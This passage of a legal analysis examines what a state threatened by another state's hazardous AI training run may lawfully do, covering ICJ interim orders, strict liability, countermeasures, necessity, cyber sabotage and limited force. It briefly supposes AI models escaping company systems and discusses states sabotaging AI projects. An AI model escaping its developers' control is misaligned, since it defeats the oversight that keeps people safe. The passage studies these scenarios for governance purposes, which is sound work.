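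France ignored both orders. It began a new series of tests on 21 July 1973, withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974 and tested again that summer. But French leaders announced that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. According to the ICJ's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the judges treated these announcements as legally binding promises. They concluded in December 1974 that Australia and New Zealand had achieved their objective, so there was nothing left to decide, and they never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

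France then moved its tests underground. When New Zealand tried to revive the case in 1995, the Court refused because the earlier dispute had concerned only atmospheric tests. A should draft its request with this in mind, because if it asked for an order against a run above a certain size, the company could split the run into smaller parts. It would be harder for the company to avoid an order that covered any further training of this model before B had assessed it.

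The 1973 orders also help A because the Court did not require proof that the fallout had harmed anyone. It was enough that the information before the judges did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage. A documented 1% risk of killing everyone should meet that low threshold. But the Court now usually requires a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to rights that are at least plausible, and it refused to halt the pulp mills in 2006. B would argue that a 1% risk is not imminent. A could answer that a training run due to start within weeks might cause the harm before any final judgment, and that extinction is irreparable.

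Judges in 1973 also disagreed about whether interim orders were binding. In 2001, in a case between Germany and the United States, the Court held that they are. B would therefore break international law by ignoring one. It might ignore the order anyway, as France did, but a government that values its reputation would have a strong reason to pause a three-month project.

A 44-day wait for an interim order fits easily into the four months before the run begins, provided that A can file now. If B's terms required six months' notice, the order would come after the run had ended. The court must also appear at first sight to have jurisdiction before it can issue an interim order, so A has no prospect of getting one against a host state that has never consented to the court's jurisdiction.

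A may not need a court order. If B's prime minister publicly announced that no training would begin before an independent assessment, A could treat this as a binding promise, provided that B intended to commit itself. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure behind the French announcements, although protests and diplomacy may have mattered as much.

### What a final judgment could order

Argentina waited almost four years for judgment in the pulp mills case, so a final judgment would probably come too late for this run and concern B's future conduct instead. Under the climate opinion, ending a breach may require B to revoke administrative decisions, and B must still perform the duty it breached. The Court could order B to withdraw its permission for the training, assess the danger and consult A.

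A court's order would be less likely to forbid the training outright, since B's wrong would be its lack of care rather than the training itself. But the order could be more specific than a general instruction to be careful. The Trail Smelter tribunal set lasting controls for the smelter, and a similar judgment might require inspections or a pause for tests partway through each run.

A could also ask for guarantees that B will not repeat the breach, such as a law on dangerous training. The ICJ orders such guarantees only in special circumstances, because it normally presumes that a state will comply in good faith. If B does not comply with the judgment, A can take it to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter. Nicaragua tried this in 1986, and the United States vetoed the resolution. A would face the same obstacle if B were a permanent member or had a close ally that was one.

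Compensation requires actual damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that damage and B's wrongful act. In 2018 the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59, including interest, for environmental damage and related costs. A could make a comparable claim if B's carelessness let a model shut down a hospital network for a day, but it could not use the court's method to calculate compensation for the death of its entire population.

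### Liability without fault

If B took proper care and a catastrophe still followed, A could recover from B only under a rule of strict liability. International law has no general rule of this kind for states. States have been willing to promise care, but the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) observes that they have accepted strict liability essentially only for activities in outer space.

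The Commission wrote the 2006 principles to complete the 2001 Articles, which cover the same activities. The principles place liability mainly on the operator, here the company, without requiring proof of fault. Under the principles, victims should receive prompt and adequate compensation, and states should require operators to carry insurance or other financial security, encourage industry funds, and ensure that more money is available if these run out.

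The principles do not bind states, and they let governments cap the operator's liability. The Commission did not try to establish which parts were already customary law. The disputed requirement of physical consequences applies here too. A could use the principles mainly as a standard for B's conduct. If B allowed a company to start the run without any insurance, A could cite them to show that B had not thought about the victims.

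The exception for space comes from the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state that launches an object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

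Canada recovered about half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs, three years after the crash, even though the treaty did not require it to prove fault. The damage was easy to trace, because the satellite's owner was known and the debris was on the ground. An AI treaty based on this one would have to settle what counts as an "object" and who counts as having launched it, which would be difficult if one company trained the model, another released it and a thief changed it.

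Compensation also becomes inadequate as the harm grows. Suppose a disaster killed all 10 million people in A and no one elsewhere, and a court valued each life at $1 million. The damages would be $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would have no financial reason to worry about the other $9 trillion, because it could never pay it. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, pay or be paid. A promise of compensation can therefore supplement precautions against smaller disasters, but B cannot offer it in place of precautions against extinction.

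### Proposals to make companies pay

Several writers in 2026 have proposed strict liability for AI, but mostly for companies in national courts. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Tsalidis (2026) would apply it to those who develop and release the most powerful systems, if these systems cause catastrophic harm. Under Porcaro's proposal, a victim could collect full compensation from either the host or the user of a model.

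These proposals cover claims that victims bring against companies under domestic law after the harm has occurred, so they would not make B liable to A. If B adopted such a law and its courts were open to foreigners, A's citizens could benefit from it. Under the 2006 principles, states should not discriminate against victims based on nationality or residence. B could also cite the law as evidence of due diligence, but it would still have to assess the training run beforehand.

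Tran looks beyond national courts to compensation schemes for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and financial crises. Tran takes from them ideas such as shared funds and channelling, which directs all claims to one responsible party so that victims need not find out which of several companies was at fault. Tran chooses not to propose an institution because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely for now.

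Even a purely national law could reduce the danger to A if it required insurance. An insurer that might have to pay $100 billion after a disaster would want to inspect the company's security. If the risk of disaster were 1%, the insurer would have to charge about $1 billion to cover its expected losses. It would charge nothing extra for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay that claim. But many of the safeguards it would demand, such as isolated networks and a reliable way to shut a model down, would also make extinction less likely.

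## What a threatened state may lawfully do on its own

If State B ignores State A's request and no court can hear the case, A can still act alone to put pressure on B. International law has no police force, so it leaves states some room for self-help. The table lists the options from mildest to most serious.

| Option | Must State B have done wrong? | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfriendly but lawful acts | No | No treaty or custom forbids the act |
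| Countermeasures | Yes, B must already be in breach | Proportionate, temporary and without force |
| Plea of necessity | No | The only way to avert a grave and imminent peril |
| Force in self-defence | There must be an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate |

### Unfriendly but lawful acts

A threatened state may harm the interests of the state hosting the training in any way that breaks none of its own international obligations, which lawyers call retorsion. The International Law Commission (2001), in its draft commentary on countermeasures, gives the examples of restricting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid. The threatened state could also publish the AI company's document, refuse visas to its staff or keep it out of government contracts.

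With 10 million people, A is a small market, and losing it might not matter much to B. But a small country can control something that data centres need. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If A made a comparable product, it could stop selling that product to B.

A's adviser would first have to check A's treaties with B. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervention, but did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries. If A and B both belong to the World Trade Organization, its rules generally forbid export bans, with an exception for essential security interests in an "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that a government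 cannot decide entirely for itself whether such an emergency exists. B would argue that a company's training run is not such an emergency.

A threatened state can protect itself at home without accusing anyone. It could isolate the control systems of its hospitals and power stations from the internet. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union also lets a member suspend communications with another country if it immediately notifies the other members. These steps would reduce the danger from some kinds of attack by an escaped model, but they would not help much against an engineered disease.

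The main advantage of retorsion is that A does not need to prove a breach. A can act immediately, and a court that later rejected A's whole theory of prevention would still have no reason to find the retorsion unlawful.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure goes further because it would normally break one of A's obligations to B, but B's earlier breach justifies it. For example, A might close its airports to B's airlines despite an aviation treaty. Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility set out the conditions for countermeasures.

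The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute dam on its own territory and, in October 1992, diverted 80 to 90% of the river into a canal. The court held that Hungary had no right to abandon the work and that Czechoslovakia's diversion was not a lawful countermeasure.

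A countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already happened. The Court found that Czechoslovakia was not in breach while it was building the substitute dam, because it could still have abandoned the works. Its breach began when it dammed the river. B would argue that buying chips and collecting data are also mere preparation, and that A must therefore wait until training starts. A should therefore rely on duties that B has to perform earlier, such as assessing the risk and notifying A. The same distinction lets A draft the orders and pass any laws it needs for its own countermeasures in advance, as long as it does not apply them before B is in breach.

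A must also call on B to comply, notify B of the measures it has decided to take and offer to negotiate. Czechoslovakia met the first requirement because it had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. A's original request for an assessment may not be enough, since A might have sent it before any breach. A second letter should state which duty B has broken, what B must do and which treaty A will suspend if B refuses. A may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate only for urgent measures that preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets that B could withdraw overnight.

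A must aim to make B comply, not to punish it. A has to resume its own obligations once B complies, so it should choose measures it can reverse. It could reopen its airports within a day, but it could not undo the publication of the company's secrets. The International Law Commission accepts that some effects will be permanent, but warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

Some obligations bind A whatever B has done. A may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the safety of B's diplomats. It could send B's ambassador home but could not search the embassy for papers about the training run. It must also respect any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states.

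#### How much pressure is proportionate

Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Czechoslovakia failed this test because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both countries.

The proportionality test does not require an exact match between the two states' measures. In a dispute arbitrated in 1978, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering an end to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost the French more than the refusal cost the Americans, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate, because they also considered the importance of the principle in dispute.

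A needs that reasoning because B would say that A has suffered only a missing study and an unanswered letter, so any costly response is excessive. A would answer that the missing study concerns a 1% chance of losing its whole population. A court would probably accept a response between these two positions. Suppose closing A's airports to B's airlines would cost them $10 million a week. After five weeks, the loss would equal the $50 million cost of the extra month of testing in the earlier example. That seems proportionate to a refusal even to examine a catastrophic risk. Stopping exports of medicine to B would not be proportionate, and it could also violate human rights.

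#### The company and other countries

A countermeasure excuses A's conduct only towards B. Incidental losses to others do not make it unlawful, so a travel company that goes bankrupt because of the flight ban has no complaint on that ground alone. But if A also breaks a treaty with State C, where the AI company rents some of its computers, C can hold A responsible.

Freezing the developer's assets is risky because the developer may have rights under an investment treaty between A and B, and lawyers disagree about whether a countermeasure against a state can override them. When Mexico taxed drinks made with a sweetener sold by American companies, it defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. Arbitrators in separate cases disagreed about whether such a defence could ever succeed against the companies. It would be safer for A to suspend an obligation it owes directly to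 B's government.

### If State A is wrong about the breach

A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If a court later decided that the duty of prevention did not cover AI training, or that B had taken proper care, A's flight ban would itself be a wrongful act, even if A had honestly believed that B was in breach. A would have to end the ban and compensate B, and B could take countermeasures in return.

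This should influence what A chooses. If the ban has cost B $50 million and A thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would reject its claim, A's expected bill is $30 million, or $3 per person in A. Even a cautious government might accept that for a reasonable chance of delaying the run. It should be much more reluctant to seize billions of dollars of B's reserves on a legal theory that no court has yet applied to AI.

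Under the final text of Article 52, A must lift its measures only if B's wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. If the company keeps training without an assessment, A may keep its measures in place while the case is pending. A may also resume its measures if B refuses to take part in the proceedings in good faith.

### Whether other states may join

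State A might want its friend State D to close its own airports too. The law is unsettled on whether states that have not been injured themselves may take countermeasures. The International Law Commission called the practice "embryonic", and Article 54 leaves the question open.

States have often acted against a wrongdoer when they were not themselves the victims, but they have rarely justified these actions as countermeasures. In 1981 the United States suspended the landing rights of Polish and Soviet airlines after Poland imposed martial law. In 1998 Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation treaty required before banning its flights. It then imposed the ban at once, saying that President Milošević's government had forfeited its right to notice "on moral and political grounds" because of his human rights record. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022,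 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although most of these governments were not victims of the invasion. Estonia has said that states may take countermeasures to help the victim of a cyber operation, while France has said they may not.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, D may not need this disputed right, because it could present itself as an injured state. D would have to send its own demand and meet the other conditions itself. The disputed right matters more if the company's model threatens only A's power grid.

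A coalition has one legal disadvantage, which is that its members' countermeasures might be disproportionate when added together. The Commission said that a state's wrongdoing does not expose it to combined countermeasures of unlimited severity. If 20 countries closed their airports to B at once, a court might find the total effect disproportionate even if each ban would have been acceptable by itself.

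### Cyber interference below the level of force

A could also consider interfering with the project through computer networks, without causing physical damage or injury. If the operation broke a rule of international law, A would have to justify it as a countermeasure or excuse it by necessity. Otherwise, A would need no justification.

The first rule to check is the ban on intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. In their essay for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen argue that whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome. An operation meant to dictate another country's choices about AI could be coercive, while a more limited one might not be. They find no rule against all cyber sabotage, much as there is none against espionage. A's purpose would be to stop or delay the training run against B's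 wishes, which looks coercive. A could reply that a risk to its own population is not a matter for B alone to decide, but this assumes that A is right about the duty of prevention.

Governments also disagree about whether international law has a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. Britain says it does not. Under that view, an operation that is neither force nor intervention would be lawful. France says an intrusion into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty. If B agrees with France, A should expect B to treat even a mild operation as unlawful.

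A would then have to rely on the law on countermeasures. Corn and Jensen doubt that the United States could use it against Chinese AI research, because that research is usually not a prohibited intervention and so gives the United States no breach to respond to. A would rely on a different breach, B's failure to take care. But the usual conditions would still apply, and they are hard to meet in a secret operation. Advance notice would give the company time to defend itself. Britain denies that states must always give notice, and A could claim urgency, but it would struggle to explain why an operation planned for months was too urgent to announce.

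Reversibility also matters. A short delay leaves the project intact, but destroying the only copy of a model does not. Interference could spread to computers in other countries or cut the power to a hospital, and A would be responsible for that. It could also increase the danger by damaging the company's safeguards or changing the model's behaviour in ways nobody noticed.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects, want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities. That would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, and a public warning would also bring a state closer to meeting the legal requirement of notice. Barnett and Scher (2025) are more pessimistic in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They rate the risk of war as high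 in a world where countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and are unsure whether such a world would be stable.

They also point out that it would require an awkward level of security, with projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt. A's position contains the same conflict, because A asks B, as part of its prevention claim, to protect the model from theft, and better protection would also make it harder for A to interfere.

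### The plea of necessity

A cannot use countermeasures if the run is dangerous despite B's proper care, or if A would have to break a promise to an innocent country. Suppose chips for the data centre pass through A's port under a transit treaty with State C. C has done nothing wrong, so A cannot hold the chips as a countermeasure against C and could only plead necessity.

Article 25 allows a state to plead necessity as an excuse for breaking an obligation only in exceptional cases. Hungary did so in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. The International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists in customary law but held that Hungary had not met the conditions.

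| Condition | Hungary in 1989 | State A now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act protects an essential interest | Met | Met |
| The peril is grave and imminent | Not met | Grave, but probably not imminent |
| The act is the only way | Not met | Not met while B might still agree |
| It does not seriously harm another state's essential interests | Not decided | Depends on the act |
| The state did not help to cause the situation | Not met | Probably met |

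A easily meets the first condition. The Court readily accepted that the environment around the dams was an essential interest of Hungary, and the survival of 10 million people is plainly a greater interest.

#### When a distant peril is imminent

Imminence is the hardest condition for A to meet. The Court said imminence goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'" and that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Hungary's scientists had reported that nobody could reliably predict the ecological effects without at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo section was finished. The judges treated this as evidence that Hungary did not yet know of a definite danger.

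But the Court did not require the harm to be close in time. A distant peril can be imminent once it is shown to be no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. This would help a country that could prove a dam was bound to ruin its water supply in 30 years. A would gain little from it, because by the company's own figure the training run will probably end without a disaster.

A could argue that exposure to the risk is itself the peril. The Court acknowledged that "peril" suggests a risk, as distinct from actual damage. If the run begins, A's people will certainly be exposed to that risk, even though they will probably survive it. The International Law Commission also accepted that experts may disagree about a peril, as long as the available evidence clearly establishes it. But A's argument leaves little meaning in the Court's words about certainty, and A would probably lose on imminence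 today. It would have a far better case if tests during the run showed the model getting out of the company's systems.

#### The other conditions

A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more. The Court said Hungary could have put gravel into the river to limit erosion and purified the water for Budapest. It also noted that the two governments were still negotiating. If B is still answering A's letters, or if A can protect itself by disconnecting some of its networks, B will say A has other ways to respond.

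Whether A's act would seriously harm someone else depends on what A does. Holding a shipment of chips for three months would cost money but would not threaten C's essential interests, whereas cutting power to a whole region would.

Hungary also failed because it had helped to create the situation. It had signed the treaty knowing what scientists then knew, and in 1989 it asked for the work to be sped up three months before suspending it. A's adviser should therefore check whether the state pension fund owns shares in the company or whether A's firms supply the data centre. A small investment would probably not matter, because only a substantial contribution defeats the plea. If A had financed a third of the project, it would struggle to argue that the danger was unexpected.

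A state that successfully pleads necessity still has obligations. The Court took Hungary's plea to imply that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful, and Hungary accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner. A threatened state would also have to resume performing its obligation as soon as the peril passed, and it could not be the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity were met.

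### The Torrey Canyon

Supporters of a broader right to act often cite the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. In March 1967 the tanker, registered in Liberia, ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside Britain's territorial waters, and leaked large amounts of oil that threatened the English coast. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn what was left, and no government protested.

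The case resembles A's in one respect, since Britain used bombs against a foreign private company's property to stop a danger from reaching its own people. But it is weak precedent for bombing a data centre:

- The wreck lay outside any state's territory, whereas the data centre is inside B.
- The oil was already spreading, so nobody could call the peril a mere possibility.
- Liberia had no means of dealing with the oil on the spot, whereas B can order the company to stop.
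- Britain offered no legal justification, so other governments had no claim of necessity to accept or reject.

Governments later agreed to a treaty on intervening against oil pollution on the high seas. It covers ships and does not give a coastal state the right to bomb a leaking refinery in a neighboring country.

### Whether necessity can excuse limited force

Some lawyers have argued that necessity might excuse a small use of force on another state's territory. The idea comes largely from Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who was the International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur on state responsibility. In a 1980 report, Ago accepted that necessity could never excuse aggression, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. But he suggested that some limited incursions might violate a state's territory without breaking that norm. His examples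 included entering a country to deal with an armed group or a natural danger there. The Commission did not decide the point at the time.

The final Articles are less favourable to the argument. Article 26 rules out any excuse for breaking a peremptory norm, and the commentary says that Article 25 is not meant to cover matters the rules on force already regulate. Those rules have their own exceptions for self-defence and Security Council authorisation. Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, argues that a separate plea of necessity would let states escape the limits they deliberately wrote into the Charter.

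A state can still argue necessity for a small incursion because the Commission's lists of peremptory norms mention aggression but not every use of force. If the incursion falls short of aggression, Article 26 does not clearly exclude the plea. Belgium has twice invoked necessity for military action, in the Congo in 1960 and before the International Court of Justice in 1999, when it defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The Court never ruled on that defence.

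State A's strongest case would be a small team that enters the data centre at night, switches off the power and leaves without hurting anyone. This would do far less damage than an air strike. But the Corfu Channel judgment counts against it, because the Court found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty even though its navy was only clearing a minefield that had already killed its sailors. State A would also have to meet every condition of Article 25, including imminence. On the present facts, Ago's argument would not excuse the operation even if a court accepted it.

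### A host state that is "unwilling or unable"

A might hope that B's neglect changes this, because several governments hold that a state may use force on another's territory without its consent if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat there. The United States relied on this doctrine in September 2014 to justify to the United Nations its strikes in Syria against Islamic State, an armed group that was attacking Iraq from there. Britain, Canada, Australia and Turkey gave broadly similar explanations for their own operations in Syria.

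The doctrine remains controversial. Mexico and Brazil have criticised attempts to widen self-defence in this way, and many other governments have never endorsed it. In a 2005 ruling on a case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice declined to say whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces when no state is responsible for them. Supporters reply that without the doctrine, a government would have to endure repeated attacks whenever its neighbour was too weak to stop them.

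A does not need to settle this debate, because even the doctrine's supporters require an armed attack. The American letter referred to a state that was unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory "for such attacks". The doctrine covers where a victim may respond and when it may do so without the host's consent, but it does not make a dangerous activity an attack.

B's failure of due diligence shows at most that B is unwilling to act. If B knowingly let a badly run chemical plant threaten people in A, it would violate its duty of prevention, but few lawyers would say that A could bomb the plant. After Chernobyl, no government claimed a right to attack the Soviet Union's other reactors.

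The position would change if someone used the model as a weapon. Suppose terrorists in B used a stolen copy to shut down A's hospitals, killing thousands, and B refused to prevent another attack. Supporters of the doctrine would probably accept A using force against the terrorists, because the violence was grave and deliberate. A would still have no right to strike a different company's training run. The law would be much less certain if the model caused the same deaths without anyone's instructions, because the doctrine was made for armed groups and international law does not treat a model as one.

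### The costs of the prevention claim

The prevention claim gives A non-forcible options at an early stage, but in making it A treats the training as lawful in principle. A would then find it harder to object if B met its requests and the company went ahead, because B would tell other governments that it had done everything A wanted. A can limit this problem by stating in its first letter that it does not accept the run as lawful or safe. But if A believes that nobody should train such a model under any conditions, the duty of prevention is poorly suited to its objective.

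The second disadvantage arises if A later claims an armed attack. B would cite months of letters in which A called the run a hazard and asked for consultations. In the *Nicaragua* case, the judges gave weight to the fact that El Salvador had not declared itself the victim of an armed attack until long after the United States began acting on its behalf. They also held that a state's failure to report to the Security Council could suggest that it did not believe it was acting in self-defence. A court could draw a similar conclusion from A's failure to claim an armed attack earlier.

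A may still plead both claims in the alternative. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Slovakia argued that the substitute dam was lawful and, if the judges disagreed, that it was a justified countermeasure. The International Court of Justice considered the second argument on its merits even though it was not Slovakia's main one. But A's two claims must be alternative legal descriptions of the same facts. A cannot say in March that the project is a private company's carelessness and then say in April, with no new evidence, that it was a military operation from the start.

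A should therefore avoid writing that no attack is taking place. It can say that it is requesting preventive measures based on the facts it now has and that it reserves its other rights. If B's army later took over the model and prepared to use it against A, the earlier letters would do little to weaken A's legal position, because A would be responding to new facts.

The third drawback is that the rule would also bind A. When a government claims that custom requires something, other states can cite that claim against it. If A argues that a 0.01% risk of human extinction requires an assessment and notice, it must also assess and give notice before it hosts a run with that risk. Since such a run would endanger every country, A would have to notify all 192 other members of the United Nations. If A also insisted on the six-month waiting period, it would have to observe that period before hosting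 such a run.

A has no large laboratory, so it would give up little by making this promise and may welcome it. The United States or China would give up much more. If either demanded that the other stop training until it had completed an assessment and consulted, the other could demand the same in return. A government that refused to let foreign officials see the risks of its own projects would then struggle to justify demanding that its rival do so.
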